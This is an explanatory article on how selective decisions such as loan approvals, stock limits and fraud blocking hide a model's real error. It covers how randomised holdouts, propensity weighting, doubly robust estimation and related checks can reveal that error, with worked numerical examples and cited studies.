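A stock limit is also a cut-off, which is why stock that varied from day to day helped the shop in the retraining example. *The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem* (Hssaine and Sinclair, 2024) works out how much this helps when past stock levels were unrelated to demand. In that case, the shop can learn how often each level of demand below its highest past stock level occurs, but not how often each level above it does.

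The shop may still have enough information to choose its stock. If an unsold unit costs 1 and a unit of unmet demand costs 4, the cheapest stock level is the lowest one that covers demand on at least 4/(1 + 4), or 80%, of days. In the stock example, this is 120 units. Hssaine and Sinclair prove that the best level is identified if demand was below the highest past stock level on at least 80% of days, and, apart from one unlikely special case, only then. Suppose the shop also knows that the best level is no higher than 140. Their formula then gives the smallest worst-case extra cost that it can guarantee:

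| Highest past stock level | Days with demand below it | Worst-case extra cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 26.7 |
| 120 | 60% | 10 |
| 121 | 80% | 0 |

The researchers note that earlier methods assumed past stock had been high enough, with no clear way for a shop to test this. Their test uses the days with the highest stock. If the shop had units left over on clearly more than 80% of those days, it can estimate the best stock level directly. If the log has few of these high-stock days, the test may be inconclusive.

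A few well-stocked days can greatly reduce a policy's worst-case extra cost. Kumar and Mouchtaki calculated this cost for the Kaplan–Meier policy with 50 records, on a scale where demand runs from 0 to 1. It was 0.043 when every record came from a day with the usual, limited stock. Replacing one record with one from a fully stocked day reduced it to 0.033, and replacing five reduced it to 0.017.

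A shop can learn the best stock level from its log without being able to learn its forecast's real error. With up to 121 units in stock, it would learn that 120 is the best level. But demand would reach at least 121 on one day in five, and the shop could not tell whether it was 140 or 1,400. It could infer only that the real error of its forecast of 100 is at least 20.2 units, with no upper limit. (The actual value is 24.) To identify the error, the shop needs some days with more stock than customers ever want. Qin and colleagues prove a similar result for stocking decisions over many days. A log can be enough to learn the best policy even when no number of records is enough to estimate that policy's cost.

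### Warning signs in the log

An operator that cannot establish these conditions can still look for patterns that often accompany a large gap. Each pattern can have a harmless cause, and a large gap can exist without that pattern.

Frequent sell-outs are the most obvious sign of a gap, but they don't prove there is one. In the retraining example, where the shop stocked exactly what it forecast, the share of sold-out days eventually rose from 60% to 100%. But a shop may choose to sell out of strawberries often because leftovers spoil, and Chen and colleagues note that frequent sell-outs do not make the hidden days different from the others if stock levels are unrelated to demand. Rare sell-outs don't rule out a large gap either. A shop that sells out on one day in 20, with 400 units of unmet demand each time, misses an average of 20 units a day. In Eijken's airline example, every flight left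 with ten empty seats while the forecast of full-fare demand fell to zero.

For a lender, the closest equivalent is falling label coverage, meaning that a smaller share of applicants has a recorded outcome. Coverage can fall because each retrained model refuses more people, but also because more high-risk people apply or because recent loans are too new to have succeeded or failed. Coverage can also stay constant while the model gets much worse. In Valdrighi and colleagues' counterexample, the lender accepted 10% of applicants both before and after retraining, but the model's real error nearly quadrupled.

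Forecasts that rise and fall with capacity may reflect the limit on sales instead of what customers want. But good planning produces the same pattern, because a cloud operator that expects more demand will add capacity. The pattern also can't appear if capacity never changes. In the stock example, a shop with a fixed shelf of 100 units would settle on a forecast of 88, its average sales. Its logged error would then stay at 14.4 and its real error at 26.4 from one round to the next.

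If the logged error jumps when the operator relaxes a limit, that is stronger evidence of a gap, because some of the hidden cases have now entered the log. If the shop raised its stock from 100 to 140 and kept its forecast at 100, its logged error would double from 12 to 24. But the error could also jump because the shop raised its stock for a festival, when demand is unusually hard to forecast. If the error does not jump, the limit may not have moved far enough. If the lender lowered its cut-off from 0.8 to 0.6, it would approve nobody new, because the riskier applicants have a repayment probability of 0.55. Its logged error would stay at 5%, and its real error at 25%.

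Finally, the operator can compare the files of recorded and unrecorded cases. If refused applicants have lower incomes and shorter credit histories than approved ones, an error figure from approved applicants may not apply to them. But this difference doesn't prove there is a gap, because the two groups may be equally easy to predict. Suppose half of the applicants repay with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1, and the lender approves only the first half. A model that predicts the likelier outcome for each group has a 10% error on both, so there is no gap. Even if the files are identical, there could still be a gap, because the lender may have refused applicants for reasons the files don't record.

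*A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) estimates an upper limit on how much selection can raise a medical model's error. In its simulations, the limit held on average when selection was modest and the sample reasonably large. The limit is less useful to an operator when decisions are highly selective, which is also when the gap may be largest.

### What the operator can conclude from different logs

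The table applies these results to the examples. For lenders, the model predicts "repays" for everyone. For the shop, the forecast is 100 units.

| What is logged | What is assumed | Real error |
|---|---|---|
| Approved applicants only, with no count of refusals | Nothing about refused applicants | Unknown |
| All applications, with outcomes for the safer 500 | Nothing about refused applicants | Range: 2.5% to 52.5% |
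| The same | No unrecorded reasons | Range: still 2.5% to 52.5%, because there is no overlap |
| All applications, with outcomes for the safer 500 and 100 of the riskier 500 | Nothing about refused applicants | Range: 7% to 47% |
| The same | Overlap and no unrecorded reasons | Point: 25% |
| Sales only | Nothing about stock | Unknown |
| Sales and stock, with stock always at 100 | Nothing about sold-out days | Range: at least 12 units, with no upper limit |
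| Sales and stock, with stock sometimes at 121 | Stock unrelated to demand | Range: at least 20.2 units, with no upper limit |
| Sales and stock, with stock sometimes above 140 | Stock unrelated to demand | Point: 24 units |
| The one-unit item, with a record of days without stock | A sensitivity bound of 11 | Range: 25% to 75% for a forecast of one unit |
| Any of these, used for a different population | Nothing about how the population changed | Unknown for the new population |

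## How does a randomised holdout reveal the hidden error?

An operator can fill in some of the missing outcomes by overriding its model in randomly chosen cases. A lender might give loans to a random one in five of the applicants its model refuses. A shop might stock far more than its forecast on randomly chosen days. These cases form a *randomised holdout*. It differs from the test set that developers hold back from training, which contains only cases whose outcomes are already on record.

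### Why the choice has to be random

In an earlier example, a lender approved 100 of its 500 riskier applicants, and 45 of them defaulted. If loan officers picked the 100, that group might not be typical of the 500. Suppose instead that a computer picks the 100 at random. Every riskier applicant then has a one-in-five chance of a loan, so there is overlap. The choice doesn't depend on missing court judgments, good impressions or anything else that predicts repayment, whether recorded or not. By chance, the 100 may still be slightly safer or riskier than the other 400, but the lender can calculate how large such differences are likely to be.

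The holdout works only if a random draw decides who gets a loan. If a loan officer refuses the selected applicants who seem most risky, who gets a loan again depends partly on reasons missing from the records. The same happens when selected applicants turn the loan down, because the lender can randomise its offers but not whether people accept them. The results also apply only to the kind of people who applied during the draw, so a lender whose applicants change has to repeat the draw.

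Some decisions should not be randomised. A hospital that ignored one sepsis alarm in 20 to see what happened would put patients' lives at risk. Overrides that add care are easier to defend. A hospital could run a routine blood test on a few randomly chosen patients who would not normally get it, but it could hardly justify passing a tube into the hearts of randomly chosen people who look healthy.

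### How to weight the outcomes

The lender's logged error, 70 defaults in 600 loans or 11.7%, is too low because the log contains all of the safer applicants but only a fifth of the riskier ones. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this. It weights each recorded case by one divided by its *propensity*, the probability that its outcome is recorded. Safer applicants have a propensity of 1, so each counts once, while riskier applicants have a propensity of 0.2, so each recorded one counts five times. The estimated error is (25 + 5 × 45) / 1,000 = 25%, which matches the real error.

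In general, let eᵢ be the model's error on case i and pᵢ the case's propensity. Let Rᵢ be 1 if the outcome is on record and 0 if it is not. For n cases, the estimate is

(1/n) × Σ Rᵢeᵢ/pᵢ.

The operator does not need to know eᵢ for the unrecorded cases, because Rᵢ is zero for them. The lottery takes no account of eᵢ, so the average contribution of case i over many repeated lotteries is

pᵢ × (eᵢ/pᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) × 0 = eᵢ.

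Averaging over all n cases gives (1/n) × Σ eᵢ, which is the real error. The estimate is therefore unbiased, although the estimate from any single lottery can be too high or too low.

The proof requires overlap and the propensities that the operator actually used. Suppose a software fault halves the number of riskier applicants who get a loan, but the lender still counts each of them five times. The lender would record 22 or 23 defaults among them instead of 45, and estimate the real error at about 14%. Operators should therefore log the propensity when they make each decision.

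### Stripe's fraud filter

In a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat explains why Stripe, which processes online payments for other businesses, needed a holdout for its fraud filter. In his simplified account, Stripe trained a model at the end of 2013 and checked it on payments from October. Stripe left out November and December because cardholders can take weeks to notice and dispute a fraudulent payment. The results looked good, so Stripe began to block every payment with a fraud score above 50.

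A year later, Stripe repeated the procedure with the same features and the same kind of model, and the results on October's payments were much worse, though Manapat gives no figures. The new model also did badly once it was in use. Fraudsters do change their methods, but Manapat says this was not the reason for such a large drop. The old model had blocked the frauds it recognised, so those payments had no outcome and dropped out of the data. Manapat explains in the abstract of an earlier talk, *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, that the next model then has fewer frauds to learn from and learns mainly to detect the kinds that the old one let through.

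Part of the decline may have come from a harder test, because the old model had already blocked the obvious frauds among October's payments. Corbin and colleagues' blood-test model removed easy cases from its own log in much the same way. Stripe needed outcomes for blocked payments to tell whether the model was worse or the test was harder.

The simplest solution in the talk is to let through a random 5% of the payments that the filter would have blocked. Manapat illustrates the calculation with invented figures for a million payments:

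| | Score below 50 | Score above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Payments allowed | 900,000 | 5,000 |
| Frauds among those allowed | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Weight of each payment | 1 | 20 |
| Estimated frauds | 10,000 | 80,000 |

The filter's recall is the share of all frauds that score above 50, which is 80,000 of an estimated 90,000, or 0.89. Without the weights, recall would appear to be 4,000 of 14,000, or 0.29. The filter's precision is 80%, because 4,000 of the 5,000 released payments were fraudulent.

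By the same figures, the filter wrongly allowed 10,000 frauds and wrongly stopped an estimated 20,000 honest payments, so its real error was about 3% of the million payments. Without a holdout, Stripe would have seen only the 10,000 frauds among the 900,000 allowed payments, a logged error of 1.1%. It would have missed the estimated 20% error among the 100,000 stopped payments.

Stripe can also weaken the feedback loop by using the weights in training. Each released payment then counts 20 times, so Stripe trains the next model on roughly the mix of payments that would exist if nobody blocked any.

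The invented figures make a holdout look easier than it is, because 9% of the payments in them are fraudulent. Stripe's *How we built it*, a later article by one of its engineers, puts fraud at about one payment in 1,000 and says that the filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. A million payments would then include about 1,000 frauds, and the filter would block about 1,000 legitimate payments. If it also caught 800 of the frauds, a 5% holdout would release about 90 of the 1,800 blocked payments, roughly 40 of them fraudulent. The estimated precision would be about 44%, with a margin of error of ten percentage points. Stripe handles billions of payments, so it can collect far more outcomes, but a small shop with its own filter might wait years for a useful estimate.

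To calculate the 0.1% figure, Stripe must have estimated how many blocked payments were honest, but the article does not explain how. Stripe clearly kept working on the problem. In another talk, *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, Senthil Nathan lists this kind of evaluation among three major problems that Stripe had "faced (and solved!)".

The same doubt applies to more recent claims about Stripe's models. Criminals often test stolen card numbers to find out which still work. The Cognitive Revolution's *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model* reports that a new model raised Stripe's detection rate for this card testing from 59% to 97%. Calculating that rate requires a count of the attacks that got through. According to American Banker's *How Stripe 'teaches' tech to beat the payments fraud exam*, Stripe labels card testing using intelligence on new attacks, analyses of fraud patterns and manual reviews.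 If the 97% is based on labels like these, it leaves out any attack that nobody recognised.

Some companies try to train fraud models without knowing the outcomes of blocked payments. In *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a fraud model for eBay on 2.06 million approved payments and 3.91 million blocked ones. A language model wrote the rule that rewarded the fraud model for blocking or passing each payment. For blocked payments, the rule relied mainly on the risk score from eBay's newest existing model.

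In a four-month test, the new model's precision, weighted by payment value, was 55.2% when it caught 80% of the fraud, compared with 47.1% for the existing system and 50.4% for a similar model trained only on approved payments. But blocked payments never receive a fraud label at eBay, so a test that needs labels can cover only approved payments. The results are evidence that the new model is better on approved payments, but they can't show whether it classifies blocked ones correctly. Releasing even a few thousand blocked payments at random would help to settle this.

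### Who pays, and who can cheat

A business that sells to a fraudster usually loses the money when the real cardholder disputes the payment. In a holdout, Stripe lets through payments that it expects to be fraudulent, so the businesses that use Stripe lose money unless it compensates them. Manapat suggests that a company give the evaluation team a fixed budget for this fraud, such as $10,000 a month. Releasing no payments also does harm, but the harm is less visible because it falls on honest customers whom the filter wrongly blocks.

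A fraudster can also get through a holdout by trying repeatedly. Suppose that a fraudster tries to buy a television ten times, and each blocked attempt has a separate 5% chance of going through. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, so the holdout would release far more fraud than its designers intended. The company would also overestimate how many fraudulent purchases the filter prevents. If 100 such fraudsters each stopped after one success, about 40 would succeed, and a weight of 20 would turn them into 800 frauds. That is roughly the number of attempts, but without the filter the fraudsters would have made only 100 purchases.

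Manapat notes that his analysis requires independent events, and repeated attempts by the same person are not independent. He recommends making one random choice per payment session, so that Stripe either allows or blocks every attempt in it. A fraudster could still start a new session, so a company might also tie the random choice to the card or device.

### Releasing more of the doubtful payments

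A uniform 5% holdout spends much of its budget on payments that are almost certainly fraudulent. Manapat therefore recommends a propensity that falls as the score rises. The company releases many payments just above the cut-off, where it is least sure, and perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000 of those with a score of 100. He illustrates this with a small invented log:

| Score | Propensity | Allowed? | Outcome | Weight |
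|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | yes | honest | 1 |
| 45 | 1 | yes | fraud | 1 |
| 55 | 0.30 | no | unknown | |
| Between 55 and 62 | 0.25 | yes | honest | 4 |
| 65 | 0.20 | yes | fraud | 5 |

The two allowed payments above 50 have a total weight of 9, of which 5 is fraud, so the precision is 5/9, or 0.56. All the frauds together have a weight of 6, so the recall is 5/6, or 0.83. The company can use the same log to test cut-offs that it has never tried:

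| Block scores above | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6/10 = 0.60 | 6/6 = 1.00 |
| 50 | 5/9 = 0.56 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| 62 | 5/5 = 1.00 | 5/6 = 0.83 |

An organisation can also test any number of new models on its holdout records, whereas an ordinary A/B test compares only the models in use. If it tries hundreds of models on a small holdout, though, the best score will probably be partly due to luck, so it should then check the winner on fresh outcomes.

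A weighted estimate from a log this small can also depend heavily on a single payment. The payment that scored 65 had a one-in-five chance of getting through. If the filter had blocked it, the only recorded fraud would be the one that scored 45, and the estimated precision and recall at a cut-off of 50 would both be zero.

Stripe met this problem when it plotted its precision and recall over a rolling 90-day window. A released payment with a propensity of one in 10,000 has a weight of 10,000, so the estimates jumped dramatically whenever such a payment entered or left the window.

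### How many outcomes a holdout needs

If an operator samples cases at random with equal propensities, it needs about

n = 1.96² × e(1 − e) / m²

outcomes to estimate an error rate of e to within a margin of m, with 95% confidence. For an error rate of 5% and a margin of one percentage point, this gives 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0001, or about 1,825 outcomes. The number of cases from which the operator draws them hardly matters, provided it is much larger than the sample. A bank with ten million customers and one with 50,000 need about the same holdout, which is a much heavier burden for the small bank.

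The lender in the example needs more outcomes, because its hidden error of 45% is close to 50%, where the margin is widest. Its 100 random loans give a margin of about ten points on the hidden error, and therefore about five points on the real error, since refused applicants are half of the total. That is much narrower than the previous range of 7% to 47%, but it may not be enough to choose between two good models. To get the real error to within one point, the lender must know the hidden error to within two, which takes 2,377 random loans. About 1,070 of those borrowers would default.

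Those defaults harm the borrowers as well as the lender, since a person who can't repay may lose access to credit for years. Under the lottery, people with identical files can also get different decisions, which some applicants would consider unfair. One could reply that the lottery at least gives people with the same score the same chance, and that a lender that never checks its refusals may turn away good borrowers indefinitely. A lender can limit the harm by making only small loans, but then it learns only how people repay small loans.

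The error rate can be above zero even when a sample contains no errors. If the rate were e, the chance of finding no errors in n independent cases would be (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper limit on e of about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. An operator that checks 300 cases and finds no errors can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%.

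Unequal propensities increase the number of outcomes an operator needs. If the draws are independent, each case the model gets wrong adds (1 − p)/p to the variance of the estimated number of errors, where p is the case's propensity. This is 4 for a propensity of 0.2, 19 for 0.05 and 9,999 for 0.0001. A common way to approximate how many equally weighted outcomes would be as informative is to divide the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights. If a holdout has 1,000 outcomes with a weight of 20 and one with a weight of 10,000, this formula gives about nine equally weighted outcomes.

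Stripe can reduce the problem because it has a score for every blocked payment, so it knows how many there are in each score range. It can multiply that number by the share of fraud in the range's sample, and the total no longer depends on how many payments it happened to release at random.

The holdout can also avoid very small propensities. Under standard sampling theory, to estimate the total number of frauds as precisely as possible for a given budget, the propensity in each range should be proportional to the standard deviation of the outcome divided by the square root of the average cost of a release. Suppose all payments have equal value and only released frauds cost anything. If the chance of fraud is q, the propensity should then be proportional to √(1 − q), so a range where half of the payments are frauds should have a propensity about seven times that of a range where 99% are.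 Manapat gives 0.05 and 0.0001 as example propensities, a ratio of 500, although he says that Stripe's actual curve was much flatter than the one he drew.

Another reason for caution about steep curves is that they rely on the scores being roughly right, which the holdout is supposed to check. If the model gives a score of 100 to a new group of honest customers, a company that releases one in 10,000 of their payments may not notice the mistake for a long time.

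### Randomising stock

A shop can reveal hidden demand by stocking more than usual on random days. In the stock example, where demand is 60, 80, 100, 120 or 140 units, a shop that forecasts and stocks 100 sells 88 units on average and has 12 left over. If it stocks 140 on a random day, it can serve every customer. Average sales rise by 12 to 100, and average leftovers rise by 28 to 40. (With a few units more than 140, the shop could also confirm that nobody went without.)

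Whether the experiment loses money depends on the relative costs of unsold units and unmet demand. If an unsold unit costs 1 and a unit of unmet demand costs 4, the 28 extra unsold units cost the shop 28, but the 12 fewer units of unmet demand save it 48, so the average daily cost falls from 60 to 40. If the costs are reversed, as they might be for something expensive that spoils quickly, the daily cost rises from 60 to 160. The shop breaks even when a unit of unmet demand costs 28/12, or about 2.3, times as much as an unsold one.

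On the well-stocked days, the forecast of 100 misses demand by 24 units on average, which is its real error. The error varies a lot from day to day, so the shop needs about 35 such days to estimate the average to within five units. If it stocks up on one random day in ten, that takes almost a year. A chain could collect the days much faster by choosing them at random in many shops. A cloud operator could use the same method by adding spare capacity in randomly chosen periods.

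A shop that wants only a better stocking rule may need fewer exploratory days. Kumar and Mouchtaki compared two sets of 100 daily sales records, again on a scale where demand runs from 0 to 1. The first came from a shop that stocked 0.9 every day, and the second from a shop that stocked 0.7 on 95 days and 1 on the other five. The Kaplan–Meier policy had essentially the same worst-case regret with both sets, although the second shop had used about a fifth less stock in total.

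They also designed a new policy that makes better use of such records. With five fully stocked days out of 50, its worst-case regret was about 40% below that of the Kaplan–Meier policy. That regret was only 5.3% above the lowest that any policy could guarantee if the shop had seen full demand on all 50 days.

The benefit depends on how the shop uses its other records. If it treats sales as demand, the ordinary days eventually outweigh the fully stocked ones. As ordinary records accumulate, the worst-case regret approaches the same level however many fully stocked days the shop has, so adding more of them can make its decisions worse. These results are calculated for the least favourable pattern of demand and assume that the shop knows a stock level that demand never exceeds. A real shop would have to guess that level, and could tell that its guess was too low if it still sold out.

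Shops may also want to test whether a better forecast raises profit. This is harder because stock left over from one day affects the next, and products compete for space. In *Experimental Designs for Multi-Item Multi-Period Inventory Control*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) study a warehouse that compares two forecasts. Both are too low because of past censoring, but the new one is less so. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that one common kind of trial overestimates the new forecast's benefit and another underestimates it.

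In a *switchback* trial, the warehouse randomly switches all its products between the two forecasts from one period to the next. The new forecast leads the warehouse to order more, so it has more stock left over. If the next period uses the old forecast, the warehouse starts that period with stock it has already paid for, which makes the old forecast look better than it is.

The stock example shows how large this bias can be. Suppose the old forecast leads the shop to stock 100 units and the new one 120, and leftovers keep until the next day at a storage cost of 1 each. A unit costs 1 to buy and sells for 5. Using the new forecast every day would raise profit by 20 a day. The new forecast leaves 12 more units unsold on average, and in a switchback trial their purchase cost counts against the new forecast while both forecasts share their value. The trial therefore measures a benefit of only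 20 − 12 = 8. If a unit costs 2 and sells for 6, the true benefit is still 20, but the trial measures a loss of 4.

The other kind of trial, the product-level trial, randomly assigns each product to one forecast for the whole period. The products with the higher forecast then take warehouse space from the others. This raises their own sales and reduces those of the products they are compared with, so the trial overstates the benefit. Chen and colleagues propose randomly reassigning each product's forecast in every period, which overstates the benefit no more than the product-level trial does. If the new forecast is equally high on average but less erratic, the switchback trial tends to overstate the benefit, while the product-level trial is approximately right when there are many products.

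Customers who switch products can distort a holdout, even one meant only to measure demand. When raspberries sell out, some people buy strawberries instead. If the shop raises only its stock of strawberries, it measures demand for them while raspberries are short, which may be higher than demand in a fully stocked shop. The shop can avoid this by raising the stock of both on the same random days.

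Holdouts of this kind miss customers who have stopped trying to buy. Stripe's *Payment fraud detection*, a guide for businesses, notes that a customer declined at checkout often does not try again. A filter can't release a payment that nobody attempts, and stocking a shop well on one random day won't attract people who gave up on it last month. To include these customers, an operator has to randomise over a longer period. For example, it could keep some randomly chosen shops well stocked for several months and see whether they attract more customers than the others.

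### Random audits and unflagged content

Some organisations learn the truth about a case only if they investigate it, so for them a holdout means also investigating cases that seem unremarkable. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) examines insurers that investigate only the most suspicious claims and warns that they can get the wrong idea of what fraud looks like. It proposes selecting claims at random, with each claim's probability of selection proportional to its predicted chance of fraud.

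This creates overlap as long as no claim has a predicted chance of exactly zero, but it has the same weakness as Stripe's steep curve. If claims with a 40% predicted chance of fraud have a propensity of 0.4, those with a 1% chance have a propensity of only 0.01, so one fraud found among them would count as 100. The paper also notes that comparing selection methods on real data would require a sample of claims that an insurer had chosen at random and fully investigated.

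The US Internal Revenue Service collects a sample of this kind through its National Research Program, which audits randomly selected tax returns, including many that would not normally attract attention. The agency uses the results to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to improve the scores it uses to pick returns for ordinary audits. Random audits take up honest taxpayers' time and worry them, although the burden does not fall only on people who fit the existing picture of a tax cheat. An auditor may also miss well-hidden income, and the return will then count as correct.

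A similar method can estimate what a content filter misses. Suppose a website's classifier flags posts for removal, and reviewers confirm that 60,000 of the flagged posts broke the rules. The reviewers then check a random 3,000 of the ten million posts that were not flagged and find six that broke the rules, or 0.2%. This suggests that the classifier missed about 20,000 posts and that its recall is 60,000 / 80,000, or 75%. Because six is a small number, the 95% range for missed posts is wide, from about 7,000 to 44,000, so recall could be anywhere from 58% to 89%. If the reviewers had found none, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 10,000 missed posts and a lower limit of 86% for recall.

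This kind of holdout harms users very little, because the posts are online anyway. Its main weakness is reviewer error. If reviewers wrongly flag one harmless post in 500, they will report about six violations in 3,000 posts even if there are none. When violations are this rare, the website needs a second opinion on each reported violation, and it should also recheck some of the posts the reviewers cleared.

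A company whose language models check each other's answers could also have a person check a random sample. In the mathematics experiment by Rajput and colleagues, the error rate measured by the verifier was about 3%, but at least 14% of the answers were wrong. A person checking 100 randomly chosen answers would have found about 14 mistakes, far more than a 3% error rate would produce by chance.

### Adding noise to find a feedback loop

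A model's predictions usually correlate with its future data even if they don't influence it, because a product that sells well this week will probably sell well next week. To test for influence, *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2014) proposes adding a small random number to each prediction before the system uses it. If the next predictions go up where the added number was positive and down where it was negative, the earlier predictions must be feeding back into the data, because nothing else connects the next predictions to the random numbers.

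In the simplest version, the strength of the feedback is the slope of a straight line fitted to the next predictions against the added noise:

slope = Cov(next prediction, noise) / Var(noise).

In the second round of retraining in the stock example, the shop forecasts and stocks 88 units and sells out on three days in five. If it stocks five more, average sales rise from 80.8 to 83.8, and if it stocks five fewer, they fall to 77.8. Average sales become the next forecast, so each unit of noise moves the next forecast by 0.6 units, which is the slope. The slope would be zero if the shop never sold out.

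The noise can be small if there are enough cases. The standard error of the slope is the standard deviation of the next predictions divided by the standard deviation of the noise and by the square root of the number of cases. If the predictions naturally vary ten times as much as the noise, 10,000 cases give a standard error of 0.1. The operator can reduce the standard error further by subtracting from each next prediction the part that could have been expected given the current one.

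Wager and colleagues tried a more flexible version, which allows for curves and jumps, on a search engine's classifier. Engineers were about to connect the classifier more closely to other predictive systems and worried that this might create harmful loops. The researchers took about 100,000 historical records, used half to fit the classifier, and added artificial feedback to the other half. Their method recovered the approximate shape of this feedback, even though the rules that produced it did not fit the method's assumptions. Because the feedback was artificial, the test is evidence that the method can detect feedback of a realistic size, but it doesn't show whether the search engine had any.

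Finding feedback also does not measure the hidden error. The shop's slope would be 0.6 whether demand on its busiest days was 140 units or 1,400. If a lender's applicants were all far from its cut-off, a little noise would change no decisions and so reveal no new outcomes.

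## What can be checked without randomising?

Some operators can't override their decisions at random. A court can't release defendants by lottery, and a bank's managers may refuse to lend to people they expect to default. Such an operator can still learn about its hidden error if its past decisions varied for other reasons, if it can put an upper limit on how much the hidden cases differ from the recorded ones, or if it can get the missing outcomes from another source. Each of these checks needs an assumption that the operator can't confirm from the log.

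### Reweighting with estimated propensities

Consider again the lender that approved all 500 of its safer applicants and 100 of its 500 riskier ones, and suppose that loan officers picked the 100. Nobody set a propensity, but the lender can estimate one:

1. It sorts applicants into groups with similar files.
2. It divides the number of approvals in each group by the size of the group.
3. It weights each approved applicant by one divided by that share.

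The lender approved 100 of the 500 applicants in the riskier group, a share of 0.2, so each approved applicant in that group counts five times and the estimated real error is again 25%. A lender with many attributes on file would replace the first two steps with a model that predicts approval.

The estimate is right only if the loan officers had no unrecorded reasons for their choices. If they picked people who made a good impression, and 60% of the other 400 would have defaulted, the real error is (25 + 45 + 240) / 1,000 = 31%, while the estimate is still 25%.

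In an early large study of such weights, *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*, Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) released records of 103 million banner adverts from Criteo, an online advertising company. Each advert showed one to six products, which Criteo's system chose partly at random, and the system logged the probability of each choice. Because these probabilities, or propensities, are known, this is the best case for reweighting.

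To evaluate a new way of choosing products, an analyst weights each logged banner by the new method's probability of choosing it, divided by the logged propensity. If the propensities are correct, these weights should average 1. For banners with one or two products, they averaged 1.000 when the new method was close to Criteo's own.

Banners with six products can be filled in so many ways that the rarest logged choice had an inverse propensity of 2.34 quadrillion. An estimate for a new method that always made that choice would give this one advert that weight, although the whole sample stood for about 130 million adverts. Lefortier and colleagues warn that the usual confidence intervals probably fail for banners with four or more products.

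A lender can run a similar check by adding up the weights of its approved applicants. The total should roughly equal the number of people who applied. If a software fault halved the number of riskier approvals but each still counted five times, the total would be 750 instead of 1,000. But a lender that estimates its propensities from the same log will pass automatically, because 500 + 5 × 100 is 1,000 however the loan officers made their choices.

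### Doubly robust estimation

Another approach is to predict the error on each case from its file. *Doubly robust estimation*, also called augmented inverse-probability weighting, combines such predictions with weights. Let mᵢ be the predicted error on case i, and let eᵢ, pᵢ and Rᵢ be the actual error, the propensity and the indicator for a recorded outcome, as before. The estimate is

(1/n) × Σ [mᵢ + Rᵢ(eᵢ − mᵢ)/pᵢ].

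The first term uses the prediction for every case. The second term corrects the first, using the recorded cases to estimate how far off the predictions are.

Suppose the lender correctly predicts an error of 5% for safer applicants but predicts 30% for riskier ones, when the right figure is 45%. Its predictions add up to 25 + 150 = 175 errors. The 100 riskier applicants it approved had 45 errors instead of the predicted 30. Each of the 15 extra errors counts five times, which adds 75 and brings the total to 250, or 25%.

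The table compares the methods when the loan officers had no unrecorded reasons, so the real error is 25%.

| Predicted error, riskier group | Propensity used | Predictions alone | Weights alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (wrong) | 0.2 (right) | 17.5% | 25% | 25% |
| 45% (right) | 0.4 (wrong) | 25% | 13.8% | 25% |
| 30% (wrong) | 0.4 (wrong) | 17.5% | 13.8% | 21.3% |

"Doubly" means that the estimate is right, given enough data, if either the predictions or the propensities are right. This doesn't protect against decisions made for unrecorded reasons. If the loan officers went by impressions missing from the file, the lender will get both the predictions and the propensities wrong, and the estimate will be 25% when the real error is 31%.

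Neither method helps if the lender refused all 500 riskier applicants. Rᵢ is zero for all of them, so their correction disappears and the doubly robust estimate is (25 + 500m) / 1,000, where m is the error the lender predicts for that group. As m ranges from 0 to 1, the estimate ranges from 2.5% to 52.5%, the same as the worst-case bounds. Weighting alone gives 2.5%, because no riskier applicants are on record.

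This situation is also common when people make the decisions. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that New Hampshire defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. If no judge releases such defendants, reweighting other defendants cannot make them representative of this group.

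### Scoring a policy with the model that chose it

An operator with no records for a group might fill in the missing outcomes with its own model's predictions. The lender's model gives riskier applicants a repayment probability of 0.55, so this method estimates the hidden error at 45% and the real error at 25%. If their true repayment probability were 0.35, the real error would be 35%, but the method would still give 25% because its estimate of the hidden error depends only on the model's predictions.

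The problem gets worse when the model is also used to make decisions, an effect called the *winner's curse*. Suppose a resettlement agency can send each refugee to any of ten cities, and a refugee has a 30% chance of finding work in every one of them, but a model's estimates vary by chance between 20% and 40%. If the agency sends each refugee to the city with the highest estimate, the model may predict employment of nearly 40%, but actual employment will still be 30%.

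In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) tested this on a simulation of refugee resettlement in the United States. They designed the data so that no way of assigning refugees could do better than random assignment. When they assigned refugees with a published algorithm and scored the result with that algorithm's own model, employment appeared to rise by about 60%. Published studies of refugee matching had reported gains of 22% to 75%.

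A second model trained on fresh data may not solve the problem, because it can make the same mistakes as the first. Bastani and colleagues prove this with an example in which the benefit of a treatment rises steadily with the dose and then collapses. Suppose the benefit reaches 1 at a dose of 0.9 and falls to zero at a dose of 1. A straight line fitted through the origin predicts a benefit of 0.95 at the full dose, so an operator who trusts it will choose the full dose, which is the only positive dose with no benefit. The line is fairly accurate on average (its mean squared error is 0.0325), and any amount of new data from the same range of doses gives the same line.

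The researchers found 55 papers published in *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024 that estimated a model from data, used it to improve a decision and reported the gain. In 53 of them, the reported gain depended on a model's predictions of what would have happened, and 35 used exactly the same model to choose and score the decisions.

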